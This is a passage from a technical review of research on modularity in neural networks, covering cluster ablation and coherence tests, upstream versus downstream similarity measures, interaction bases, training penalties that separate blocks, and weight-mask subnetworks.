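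The team trained the CIFAR-10 networks with dropout but without pruning. In the clusterability study, VGG networks trained that way were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. Yet clustering picked out some important groups in the CIFAR-10 networks, so the algorithm can evidently find such groups even when a network's n-cut is not unusual.

Clustering could also produce this pattern if it merely sorted the units of a layer by the strength of their connections. Removing the ten strongest units would do more damage than removing ten random ones, and removing the ten weakest would do less. Clusters would then rank first or last unusually often, which would raise the Fisher statistic even if no cluster had its own subtask. The random groups match each cluster in size and layer but not in connection strength, so a control that also matched strength would help to separate specialization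 from sorting.

This explanation fits VGG-16 less well. Sorting would produce unimportant groups as well as important ones, and the effect measure is biased downward, so sorting would be unlikely to raise the average above 1 under all four methods.

### Results for coherence

The study's most intuitive illustration comes from the version of the halves task in which the network adds the two digits. The team correlated the activity of each first-layer unit with each pixel, flipped signs so that opposed units would not cancel out, and averaged the resulting maps within each cluster. Almost every cluster responded mainly to one half of the image, more clearly than random groups did. This is the hoped-for division of labour, but the clustering method makes it easier to find because the pixels are also points in the graph, so first-layer units that rely on the same pixels tend to end up in the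 same cluster.

The team used visualization scores in the main experiments but did not report visualizations for ResNet-18.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 1.32 / 1.003 | 1.21 / 1.024 | 1.34 / 1.020 | 1.36 / 1.026 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 1.10 / 0.998 | 1.02 / 1.004 | 1.09 / 0.933 | 1.05 / 0.925 |
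| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.46 / 0.871 | 1.00 / 1.013 | 2.34 / 1.327 | 2.67 / 1.379 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.72 / 1.043 | 1.90 / 1.076 | 1.82 / 1.066 | 1.85 / 1.056 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.91 / 1.061 | 2.23 / 1.099 | 1.87 / 1.046 | 2.01 / 1.081 |

The Fisher statistic is significant in 15 of the 20 cells. Hod and colleagues describe the clusters as reliably coherent by this measure, but that claim is too strong for the small convolutional networks, where none of the four methods gave a significant result. All four methods gave significant results in both ImageNet networks, but the effects are modest. An effect measure of 1.05 corresponds to a score about 10% above that of an average random group.

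The largest effects come from the activation graphs of the CIFAR-10 networks, where the test is close to circular. The algorithm grouped units whose activity rises and falls together (or in opposition), and the test then measured whether one image could excite them together, again ignoring signs. Such groups are likely to score well. Weight-based clusters avoid this problem because the algorithm did not use activity to find them. Their coherence is better evidence that structure and function are connected, at least in the ImageNet networks.

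The random groups come from the same trained network as the clusters, so the comparison shows that clusters are more coherent than other groups in that network, but not that training caused this. Running the visualization test on untrained networks would have helped settle the question.

The class measures were rarely significant. The class range was significant in 2 of 20 cells, both for weight clusters in the CIFAR-10 networks, and its effect measure was below 1 in every cell. Output entropy was significant in at most 4 of 20, with small effects. The contrast between overall and class-specific damage was clearest in VGG-16. Removing one of its clusters reduced accuracy more than removing a random group did, but the loss was spread more evenly across classes, as the class range was smaller, with Fisher statistics between 0.49 and 0.70.

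Clusters may lack class-specific structure because they handle general-purpose steps, such as detecting edges or textures, which many classes need. The published figures pool all the layers of a network, so they cannot show whether clusters near the output are more tied to classes than those in early layers. Filan later called the absence of class-specific structure a negative result. If units represent features that people would recognize, some of those features should matter more for some classes than for others, and the clusters should reflect that.

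### Weights or activations, and the number of clusters

Hod and colleagues found no clear overall difference between the four clustering methods. Weight clusters did better on importance in VGG-16 and the fully connected networks, while activation clusters did better on visualization scores in the CIFAR-10 networks. They had expected weight-based clustering to do worse because it uses no information about how the network behaves on real images. They also thought layer-by-layer clustering might do worse because it ignores the rest of the network.

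The study's most useful practical finding may be that software can propose groups worth examining from the weights alone, without a set of inputs. That would help a safety inspector, who may not know which inputs trigger the behaviour in question.

The team repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with 8 and 12 clusters instead of 16, and the overall pattern changed little. For whole-network weight clustering, the Fisher statistic for importance was 1.85 with 8 clusters, 1.63 with 12 and 1.50 with 16, and the effect measure was below 1 in all three cases.

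### Could the clusters be groups of near copies?

Networks often contain redundant units, which have similar weights and activity, so clustering by either would tend to group them together. Such a group would be coherent. It might also be important, because removing it would remove every copy of some feature, whereas removing a random group would leave some copies in place. But it would be a single feature stored several times, which is less interesting than a group of different units that cooperate on a subtask.

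Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy is not the whole explanation. Clustering by activations should find near copies better than clustering by weights does, yet the groups it found were not consistently more important or coherent. This argument is persuasive for importance, but less so for the visualization scores of the CIFAR-10 networks, where the activation clusters did far better.

Their other argument comes from VGG networks trained without dropout or L2 regularization. Dropout encourages a network to store information in several units, and L2 regularization encourages each unit to draw on many others, so networks trained without them should be less redundant. All four effect measures for importance rose, with the one for whole-network weight clustering going from 0.682 to 1.033. The Fisher statistics rose for activation clusters but fell for weight clusters, from 1.50 to 1.27 for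 the whole network and from 1.15 to 0.94 by layer. The last figure is below the reference value, so redundancy may well account for some of the importance of weight clusters. The published visualization figures for these networks are the same as the ablation figures, apparently through a copying error, so they provide no further evidence.

### What the clusters are good for

*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up workshop paper by the same six people, measured clusterability and tested function in one procedure. It concluded that image classifiers up to the scale of ImageNet are often highly clusterable and locally specialized. "Highly" is generous, because a lot of connection strength runs between clusters even in the networks that pass the shuffle test. Filan's thesis is more cautious and notes that not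 all the groups found are important or coherent.

Hod and colleagues present the method as a way to screen networks for groups that deserve closer study. They acknowledge that importance and coherence may not be reliable signs of a function that people can understand. The tests also don't show what a group does or how it relates to other groups.

The Fisher statistic tests all of a network's clusters together, so a significant result does not identify which clusters are special. Screening clusters individually will turn up some by chance. A random group has a one-in-20 chance of ranking first among itself and 19 others, so in a network with 100 clusters, about five would rank first by luck, and studying those would waste time. Drawing several hundred random groups for each promising cluster would remove most of these false positives but would take more computation.

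To confine a learned search process, we would need to know how its cluster interacts with others, including whether another cluster could take over its work, which ablating one cluster at a time cannot reveal. Filan concludes that clusters play some functional role but that it is still unclear what that role is, and suggests investigating it with finer automated measures, descriptions written by language models, and manual inspection.

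## Clustering units by what drives them and by what they affect

Researchers can cluster units by function directly, instead of clustering a network's weights and examining function afterwards. They score how similarly each pair of units behaves, then group the units that score high together. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) did this for several hundred digit classifiers, using eight ways of scoring the pairs, and found that the choice of score mattered much more than they had expected.

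### Upstream and downstream similarity

Two units are similar upstream if the same changes in the input drive both, and similar downstream if changing either one alters the output in the same way.

One upstream measure is covariance. If hᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on input x, h̄ᵢ is its average, and there are K inputs, then

Sᵢⱼ = |Σₓ (hᵢ(x) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(x) − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1).

One downstream measure is output sensitivity. The derivative ∂yₘ/∂hᵢ is the rate at which output m changes as the activation of unit i changes, and

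Sᵢⱼ = |Σₓ Σₘ (∂yₘ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₘ/∂hⱼ)| / K.

Lange and colleagues also used a second upstream measure, which compares the pixels that two units are sensitive to. Their second downstream measure captures how much one unit's effect on the network's error depends on the other unit's activation.

They used each of the four measures in a raw and a normalized form. The normalized form divides Sᵢⱼ by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), so it runs from 0 to 1. Normalizing also solves the rescaling problem of weight graphs, because the normalized scores stay the same when a ReLU's weights are rescaled without changing what the network computes.

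The two kinds of similarity can conflict. For example, a hypothetical network takes the readings of two dials and outputs their sum and their difference. It has four hidden units, LS, LD, RS and RD, where the first letter gives the dial the unit copies (left or right) and the second gives the output it feeds (sum or difference). If the dials vary independently, covariance pairs LS with LD and RS with RD. Output sensitivity pairs LS with RS and LD with RD, which is also a valid grouping.

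### Newman's Q

To turn similarities into clusters, Lange and colleagues looked for the partition with the highest Q, the score that Béna and Goodman applied to wiring. Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman developed it for social and biological networks. It is

Q = Σ (w − s²), summed over all clusters.

Here w is the share of all similarity that lies between members of the cluster, and s is the share credited to its members when each pair's similarity is split equally between its two units. If similarity were spread at random, in proportion to each unit's total, w would be about s².

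Suppose the two dials have a correlation of 0.25. Normalized covariance gives the pairs LS–LD and RS–RD a similarity of 1 and the other four pairs a similarity of 0.25, for a total of 3. Grouping the units by dial gives each cluster w = 1/3 and s = 1/2, so Q = 2 × (1/3 − 1/4) = 0.17. Putting all four units in one cluster gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. Grouping them by output gives Q = 2 × (1/12 − 1/4) = −0.33, which is worse than keeping them in one cluster.

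In the same symbols, n-cut is the sum of 1 − w/s. It counts every cluster equally, whereas tiny isolated groups add almost nothing to Q. Maximizing Q also determines the number of clusters, which n-cut users have to choose.

Finding the best partition exactly is intractable, so the team approximated it in two steps. The first step split the units in two according to the signs of an eigenvector, then kept splitting the resulting groups as long as Q rose. The second step repeatedly picked a random unit and reassigned it, usually to a cluster that raised Q but occasionally to one that lowered it slightly, and recorded the best partition so far. Leaving out either step gave equal or lower scores.

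Q subtracts a chance level derived from the theory of randomly connected graphs. Lange and colleagues caution that this level may not be right for similarities between units. For comparison, they also scored 100 untrained networks of each shape.

### Dropout and near copies

The main experiment used fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained on MNIST digits. The team varied one regularizer at a time, using nine strengths of L2 penalty, seven of L1 penalty and 14 dropout rates from 5% to 70%. They trained nine networks at each of these 30 settings, for a total of 270. They also trained 45 networks with 256 units per layer and 45 with five hidden layers. More than 300 networks remained after they discarded any with less than 80% accuracy. They clustered each hidden layer separately.

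They had made four predictions, and all four were wrong to some degree. They expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many units, but it raised Q more than either penalty did, especially by upstream measures. They expected L2 to do little and L1 to raise Q. In fact L2 raised it modestly, and L1 had a surprisingly weak effect. They also expected the eight measures to agree. (The paper shows the sizes of these effects only as graphs.)

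Dropout hardly changed the number of clusters, which was rarely above six, so it must have raised Q by sharpening the contrast between clusters. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout makes the units in each cluster behave like near copies, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout makes weight graphs more clusterable. The explanation is plausible, but the contrast could also have sharpened because different clusters became less alike, and a stable number of clusters doesn't rule that out.

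If they are right, a high Q in a network trained with dropout is mostly a sign of redundancy. Lange and colleagues themselves say it has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "module".

In the wider networks, dropout's advantage was much smaller and L1 began to raise Q by downstream measures, although too strong a penalty soon ruined accuracy. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) later found a far larger effect of this kind. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units to apply five arithmetic rules to the same pair of numbers, with a separate block of outputs for each rule. They estimated how much removing each weight would change each block, and scored how far the important weights served one rule rather than several. For the deepest hidden layer's weights, the median score was 0.277 without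 a penalty and 0.883 with a strong L1 penalty. An L2 penalty of the same strength had a smaller effect.

The two studies are compatible. Shi and colleagues used a downstream score, and their tasks had separable outputs, unlike single-digit recognition. Correlations between units, an upstream quantity, changed unevenly across layers as the penalty grew. So L1 may make units more specialized in how they affect the output without making them fall into clear groups by how they respond to the input.

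### Two partitions of the same layer

For their main result, Lange and colleagues compared the partitions of each layer from all eight measures, using a score between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical). Partitions from different upstream measures generally resembled each other, and so did those from different downstream measures. But upstream partitions had little in common with downstream ones, including in the wider and deeper networks.

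A layer might have many partitions with nearly the same Q, so two searches could return different ones by chance. To check for this, the team took the best partition for one measure and computed its Q on the similarities from another. The dial example used the same calculation, and grouping by output scored −0.33 on upstream similarities. The team's test confirmed the division between upstream and downstream.

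The agreement among downstream measures is weaker evidence than it seems. In a ReLU network, small changes in a hidden unit change the outputs in proportion, and the error depends on the unit only through the outputs. The two downstream measures therefore use the same derivatives and differ only in how they weight the outputs. They should agree in any network, and much of their agreement was present before training. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. Training also made the upstream and downstream partitions slightly more similar, though they remained very different.

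A network may therefore have no single set of modules, because the grouping depends on whether units are clustered by what drives them or by what they affect. The same choice arises in language models. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that detects "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". Clustering by what drives each neuron would group it with other neurons that detect "Ireland", while clustering by what each neuron affects would group it with others that promote "Dublin".

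In the ablation study by Hod and colleagues, the activation graphs grouped units by correlation, which reflects what drives them, but the study measured importance by removing groups and observing the output, which reflects what the units affect. This mismatch may partly explain the weak results.

Upstream clusters can also change substantially while the whole layer carries much the same information. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes a digit classifier trained with an extra penalty that pushed units with the same preferred digit to respond alike. As the penalty's weight rose from 0 to 50, the similarity between the new and original arrangements of units fell from 1.00 to 0.28. Yet three standard measures that compare whole layers stayed above 0.93 up to a weight of 10.

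The two kinds of grouping can also develop together. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself at each time step, trained to separate two mixed signals. A penalty discouraged two groups of units from sharing information. The correlations between the network's units gave a Q of 0.375, and the two groups also came to feed different outputs. A score for this specialization averaged 0.173, compared with 0.021 without the penalty, but varied widely between runs.

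Lange and colleagues acknowledge that digit recognition may have no meaningful modular solution, and that upstream and downstream groupings may match more closely in larger networks with more structured tasks. They didn't ablate any clusters, so they haven't shown that either kind of partition consists of modules.

### Modules that no group of units contains

All eight measures assume that a module is a set of whole units. Suppose one unit holds the sum of the readings on a left and a right dial, and another holds the left reading minus the right. Each unit depends on both dials, so removing either unit damages both readings. But half the sum of the two activations is the left reading, and half their difference is the right reading, so the network represents the readings separately, along directions that combine the two units.

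Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such directions in recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. They took two unrelated tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, and tested for double dissociation. This standard from neurology requires that removing one part damages only the first task and removing another damages only the second.

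In networks with tanh units, removing whole units gave a dissociation score of 0.00, and searching for a better assignment of units raised it only to 0.08. Rotating the activations first, so that the parts could be mixtures of units, raised the score to 0.37, and a more general linear map raised it to 0.47. In networks with softplus units, removing whole units gave a score of 0.59.

Saha and colleagues report similar separations in image and language models, between content and style and between syntax and meaning. The evidence there is weaker because they only checked which inputs had similar activations, and did not test how removing a part changes the model's behaviour. Researchers must also specify in advance which two functions to separate, so the method can only confirm divisions they already suspect.

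### Measures that do not depend on the parameters

If the right parts can be mixtures of units, a measure of modularity should give the same result however the network mixes them. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that many different sets of weights compute the same function, which they call degeneracy. In the dial network, for example, the two units behind the weights of 5 and −5 always have the same activation, so weights of 50 and −50, or two zeros, would produce the same output. Setting both weights to zero also removes the apparent connection between the parts.

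Their proposal, the interaction basis, describes each layer by new directions instead of units. It uses two tables, one of how activations vary together and one of how they jointly affect the output. These are close relatives of covariance and output sensitivity, so the method combines the upstream and downstream views. It works in three steps:

1. Rotate and rescale the activations so that the directions are uncorrelated and equally variable, and drop any direction that never varies.
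2. Rotate again so that no two directions affect the output alike. This preserves the first step, because rotating uncorrelated directions of equal variability leaves them uncorrelated.
3. Rescale each direction by its effect on the output, and drop those with none.

Apart from flipped signs and some special cases, the result is the same after any reversible linear mixing of the layer's activations, provided that the next weights undo the mixing. Two directions in the same layer are no longer similar in what drives them or in what they affect, so Lange's method cannot cluster them, and modules have to be found from the interactions between layers.

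To find modules, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest dividing the strength of each link between modules by a noise threshold, then minimizing the sum of the logarithms of the results. With a threshold of 0.01, two links of strength 0.1 count as much as one link of strength 1, because log 10 + log 10 = log 100. Adding the strengths instead would make the single link count five times as much as the two weaker links together. The formula rests on a rough argument about how links restrict the freedom to change weights inside a module.

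The same argument gives a reason to expect modules. If two modules don't interact, changing the weights of one does not reduce the freedom to change the weights of the other, so modular networks should tend to be more degenerate. Theory also predicts that training favours degenerate solutions. Bushnaq and colleagues present this as a tendency, all else being equal. Real networks may have no modular solution that performs well.

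A companion study, *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024), tested a variant that measures effects on the next layer rather than on the final output. It applied the variant to five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. Such networks represent numbers as waves of several frequencies, so a good method should find a module for each frequency. After some tuning, maximizing Q on the logarithms of the interactions came close to this in one hand-picked network, but the results for the others were less clear. The study found no evidence of modularity in two small language models, GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M.

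That negative result may reflect the method more than the models. The method can find at most as many features as a layer has dimensions, and the team suspects that language models represent more. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) builds on the work on degeneracy but looks for parts in the weights. It splits all of a network's weights into a sum of simple components and tries to use as few of them as possible for each input. In principle, one component could both detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin", two steps that would be separated by clustering neurons only by what drives them or only by what they affect.

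## Cutting pre-trained layers into separate blocks

If a network's layers could be split into blocks that hardly interact, researchers could study one block at a time. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested how close ordinary trained networks come to this. They cut layers into blocks, measured how much of the connection strength stayed inside them, and then trained networks to keep the blocks apart. The team later changed its conclusion about what the separated blocks do, and the July 2025 version has a new title, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*.

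### Clusterability as a share of the weights

The measure applies to the weights between two neighbouring layers. Each block contains some of the units on the input side and some on the output side. If Wᵢⱼ is the weight between input unit i and output unit j, the clusterability is

C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs in the same block) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs).

C is 1 if no weight crosses between blocks. If the weights have no structure and the k blocks are equal in size, each unit shares its block with 1/k of the units on the other side, so C is about 1/k. That gives 0.5 for two blocks and 0.25 for four.

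In the earlier two-input network, the straight connections have weights of 4 and the crossed ones have weights of 1. If each straight pair forms a block, C = (16 + 16) / (16 + 16 + 1 + 1) = 0.94. Without squaring the weights, C would be 8/10 = 0.80, so squaring makes the blocks look more separate.

The team's first paper on the subject, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), used unsquared weights. It also called the score, C, "enmeshment", which is confusing because a higher score means the blocks are more separate, with less weight running between them.

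The team found the blocks by adapting spectral clustering to a single layer. The algorithm divides each weight by the square roots of the total strengths of the two units it joins. It then runs k-means on the units, using the singular vectors of the resulting matrix as their coordinates. A second version replaces the weights with a measure of how similarly they change during training.

### How enmeshed ordinary layers are

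The team cut layers into blocks in small classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and in Pythia-70m, a small language model that other researchers had trained. In the CIFAR-10 network, the best score was about 0.6 with two blocks, and it fell as the number of blocks rose. The scores for Pythia-70m were similar. The last column shows the same model after two more epochs (passes through the data) of training with a penalty on weights that connect different blocks.

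| Blocks | Chance value, 1/k | Pythia-70m | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Golechha and colleagues conclude that blocks in pre-trained models are highly enmeshed. Even the score of 0.6 for two blocks may not reflect any structure, because the chance value of 1/k assumes blocks of equal size. If one block has 72% of the units on each side and the other has 28%, a layer without structure scores 0.72² + 0.28² = 0.60.

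The scores below chance are odd, however, because an algorithm that looks for well-separated blocks should slightly beat chance even on random weights. Either the blocks did not come from such a search or the search worked badly. The algorithm printed in the 2024 paper may be flawed, because it runs k-means separately on the input units and the output units and has no step for matching input groups to output groups. In the two-input example, pairing each input with the wrong output would lower C from 0.94 to 0.06. The scores therefore show that these particular blocks are enmeshed, but a better division may exist.

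This result seems compatible with *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which found that many trained networks are clusterable. That study's strongest evidence was for relative clusterability, meaning that a network is more clusterable than shuffled copies of itself. Such a network can still have most of its connection weight running between clusters however it is divided. This was true of the digit classifiers even with dropout, so Golechha and colleagues would call their clusters enmeshed too.

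Comparing a trained network with shuffled copies is the right way to test whether training creates structure. But the absolute share that passes between blocks matters more for confining a learned search process. Engineers who want to monitor everything that passes between two blocks gain little from knowing that a shuffled network would pass more.

### What the penalty shows about the score

For the image classifiers, the team trained a network for one epoch, fixed four blocks, and trained for ten more epochs with the penalty. C reached 0.99 with similar performance. So a low score in an ordinary network does not mean that the task requires so much traffic between blocks, because ordinary training does not penalize that traffic.

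Even when C is high, connections between blocks can also hold much of the total absolute weight. With eight equal blocks, each unit has seven possible connections to other blocks for every one inside its own. If every connection inside a block has weight 1 and every connection between blocks has weight 0.09, C is 0.946, the score that Pythia-70m reached after training with the penalty. But the connections between blocks still have 39% of the total absolute weight. The real weights are less uniform, so the true share may be quite different, and it can't be calculated from C alone.

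### Smaller circuits, but not more specialization

To test whether separated blocks are easier to understand, the team looked for the circuit behind each class. They removed connections that did not contribute to recognizing the class and counted the remaining weights. On CIFAR-10, the circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more weights on average than those in the separated one, ranging from 33% to 90% more by class. On digits, the average difference was about 38%.

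This may follow almost automatically from the penalty. Separating a layer into four blocks removes most of the influence of three quarters of its connections, so less is left to include in a circuit. Comparing the network with an equally sparse one without blocks would show whether the blocks themselves help.

The claims about function changed more between versions. In the 2024 paper, the team turned on one block of the CIFAR-10 network at a time by setting the activations of the others to zero, then turned off one block at a time. A block is sufficient for a class if the network recognizes that class with only this block on, and necessary if the network fails to recognize it when only this block is off. Individual blocks came close to recognizing some classes on their own. Golechha and colleagues concluded that blocks specialize. They repeated this conclusion in the February 2025 version,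 where one block was both sufficient and necessary for trucks and another for deer.

These tests did not compare the blocks with groups of units in an ordinary network, and those groups may also differ in which classes they help recognize. Before ablation, accuracy exceeded 95% for every class, far higher than such a small network would likely reach on new photographs, so the results probably come from images in its training set.

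The February version added an experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model, fine-tuned with and without the penalty. For each test example that the intact model got right, the team turned on each of the four blocks alone and counted how many failed. All four failed on about 30% of examples in the ordinary model, but on only about 1% in the separated one. In the main text, the team interpreted this count as the number of blocks an example needs, which made the separated model look specialized.

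But according to an appendix to the same version, a count of one means that one block failed alone and each of the other three gave the right answer alone. Blocks that can replace each other are redundant, which is nearly the opposite of specialized. A single block may also appear sufficient simply because the rest of the model does most of the computation, since a transformer adds each layer's output to information that bypasses the layer.

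The July version includes comparisons with networks trained without the penalty. It concludes that the separated models have smaller circuits but do not show more task specialization. One appendix still gives the earlier interpretation of the GPT-2 result. Golechha and colleagues withdrew the preprint of the 2024 paper the next day.

### An outside test of the penalty

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* supports the revised conclusion but complicates it. It compares three ways of training a four-block image classifier on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The first is ordinary training, and the second uses the separation penalty. The third makes the blocks compete by keeping only the most active one on for each image, with a training term that encourages the network to use all four equally.

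The study measures class information, which is how much knowing the most active block tells us about the class of the image. With four blocks, the maximum is ln 4, or 1.39. It also assigns each class to the block that is most active for it, then removes one block at a time and compares the drop in accuracy on that block's classes with the drop on all other classes. The table gives the difference between the two drops, in percentage points, for two layers. The last column shows how evenly the classes are divided among the blocks in those layers, where 4 is perfectly even.

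| Training | Accuracy | Class information | Difference in loss, two layers | Blocks with classes, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 10.6, 6.8 | 3.4, 3.3 |
| Separation penalty | 57.7% | 0.049 | 21.9, 13.9 | 2.5, 1.7 |
| Competition | 57.8% | 0.649 | 11.0, 18.2 | 4.0, 4.0 |

The penalty had almost no effect on class information, but it doubled the class-specific damage from ablation in both layers. These results are compatible because a few blocks dominated the separated network. If the same block is usually the most active, knowing which block is most active reveals little about the class, even if removing that block harms some classes much more than others. The evidence against specialization is therefore weaker than the class information alone suggests. The ablation result for the ordinary network also shows why the 2024 tests needed a control. Removing a block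 from that network hurt some classes more than others, even though its blocks were arbitrary groups of units.

The penalty lowered accuracy by about one percentage point here. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of smaller photographs, the separated network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one (49.0% compared with 47.8%), though the difference is within the variation between runs. Competition produced far more class information without restricting the weights between blocks, and its blocks specialized because of how the network used them.

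### How sparse the connections have to be

In their two-digit study, Béna and Goodman fixed the structure before training by choosing what fraction p of the possible connections between the two groups of units to include. Their score Q is here the share of all connections that lie inside the groups, minus 0.5. It is similar to C, but it counts connections instead of squaring weights. A Q of 0.4 means 90% of the connections are inside the groups.

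The network has to report the first digit if both digits are even or both are odd, and the second digit otherwise. For a 0 followed by a 3, the answer is 3.

The published study measures specialization in three ways:

- **Probing:** a separate small network learns to read each digit from the activity of one group.
- **Ablation:** a shared readout learns to name both digits from both groups, and the researchers then silence one group and see which digit suffers.
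- **Correlation:** the researchers hold one digit fixed, vary the other, and check how similar a group's activity remains.

Each measure is rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. A group's result is its score on the first digit minus its score on the second, and the network's specialization is half the distance between the two groups' results. Suppose a probe on the first group reads the first digit with 91% accuracy and the second with 28%. Chance is 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.2, and the group's result is 0.7. If the second group has the same scores with the digits swapped, its result is −0.7, and the network's specialization is 0.7. If both groups recognized both digits perfectly, the specialization would be 0.

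The clearest thresholds come from the first version, published in 2021, in which each group had 100 units. Béna and Goodman measured specialization with correlation, a probe through a narrow layer of five units, and weight masks. By correlation and probing, specialization began to rise only above a Q of 0.49, where fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the groups exist. That is fewer than 100 of 10,000 in each direction, for a task that needs one bit. By weight masks, specialization rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4, or p about 0.11. A network with a Q of 0.35, which looks strongly modular, could still show almost no specialization.

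Even Pythia-70m with the penalty might not meet this standard. Its C for two blocks is 0.983, the same as a layer in which every weight between blocks is 13% as large as every weight inside a block. That layer's Q, computed on absolute weights, would be 0.38. A threshold from a two-digit task may not hold in a language model, but a C close to 1 is not enough to assume that two blocks do different things.

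### When separation does bring specialization

The first version's title, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, suggests that sparse connections are enough to produce specialization. The published version adds other conditions, based on experiments. Specialization was much weaker when both groups saw both digits. Group size then mattered most, and the groups specialized when they were too small for one group to recognize both digits. Specialization disappeared when the two digits were strongly correlated, since a group that knows one digit can then guess the other. It was stronger when the groups saw letters from two separate sets, because learning one set helps less with the other.

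Béna and Goodman also found that specialization can change while a network is running, so a single test at the end of a run would not show the change. With fixed images and many connections, specialization dropped as soon as the groups began to communicate. With noisy images, it kept falling because each step gave the groups new information to share.

Their measures can also miss a division of labour. In networks where each group has its own output and the more confident output is used, one group often produced all the final answers while the other supplied it with information. The answering group needed information about both digits, so it scored as less specialized even though the two groups had different roles. Similarly, a group that compares plans and a group that supplies it with facts could look equally unspecialized on a test that measures only what information each group contains.

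Structure thus predicts function only under fairly narrow conditions. Cutting connections limits the information one group can get from another, which forces a group to specialize if it has no other source for that information or lacks the capacity to do everything itself. Some sparsity penalties have produced parts that networks can recombine, but separation alone does not give groups different functions. If several blocks receive the same input and each has enough capacity, they can all learn the same thing, as the blocks in GPT-2 small may have done. Separating blocks within one layer also has little lasting effect if the next layer can freely mix their outputs.

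## Finding subnetworks with weight masks: specialization without reuse

Blocks that a training penalty keeps apart can still learn the same thing. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) investigated whether ordinary networks also duplicate work. They identified the individual weights that a trained network needs for a subtask, and concluded that networks tend to use different weights for different operations and to relearn the same operation in each place they need it.

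### Masking weights instead of units

Csordás and colleagues object to methods that sort units into groups, because the weights do the computing and a unit can do little more than pass signals along. Suppose a hidden unit receives the left dial's reading through one weight and the right dial's reading through another. Under a unit-based method, the two readings would appear to share a part, although they have no weight in common.

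Their method learns a mask, which keeps some weights and switches off the rest:

1. Train the network on the full task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a subtask that the network can already do. This is usually a subset of the training examples, such as the additions in a mixture of additions and multiplications.
3. Give each weight an adjustable number l, which sets the probability of keeping that weight at σ(l) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˡ). Every probability starts at 0.9.
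4. Switch each weight on or off at random according to its probability, run the network on the subtask and measure the error.
5. Adjust the l values to reduce the error plus a penalty, which is α times the sum of all the l values. Repeat steps 4 and 5 thousands of times.
6. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5 and set the others to zero.

The switches have to be fully on or off, because a mask with intermediate values could rescale the weights and change what the network computes. This makes them hard to train, because training relies on calculating how the error responds to a slight change in l, and a slight change usually doesn't flip the switch.

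The team therefore set each switch using a smooth quantity called a Gumbel-sigmoid sample,

s = σ(l − ln(ln U₁ / ln U₂)),

where U₁ and U₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. (The general formula also has a temperature setting, which the team left at 1.) The weight stays on if s is above 0.5, which happens with probability σ(l). For example, l = 2.2 gives a probability of 0.9. If U₁ = 0.5 and U₂ = 0.8, then s = 0.74 and the weight stays on. If U₁ = 0.01 instead, s = 0.30 and the weight goes off.

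When calculating the adjustments, the team treated the switch's position as s, which changes smoothly with l. This shortcut, called a straight-through estimator, makes the adjustments approximate.

The penalty pushes every l down equally hard, so the mask keeps a weight only if training on the subtask pushes its l back up. If α is too small, the mask keeps unnecessary weights and exaggerates how much two subtasks share, but if it is too large, the mask loses weights that the subtask needs. The team chose α by training a mask on the full task. They raised α until accuracy fell, then lowered it until the masked network did nearly as well as the original.

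### Two tests and two overlap scores

Csordás and colleagues tested networks for specialization and reuse. A network specializes if it uses different weights for very different functions. It reuses weights if it uses the same ones whenever it performs the same function.

They measured the overlap between two masks in two ways. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides that same number by the number of weights in the smaller mask. Suppose one mask keeps 100 weights, another keeps 400, and 80 weights are in both. The IoU is 80/420 ≈ 0.19, which suggests that the subtasks are nearly separate. But the IoMin is 80/100 = 0.80, which shows that the smaller mask shares most of its weights with the larger.

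Nobody knows how much overlap a modular network should have, so the team relied mainly on accuracy. They applied the mask for one subtask and tested the network on another. They also inverted masks, which removes the weights that the original mask keeps and restores the ones it removes. If two subtasks use separate weights, a network with the mask for one inverted should fail at that subtask but still perform the other.

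### Different operations: addition and multiplication

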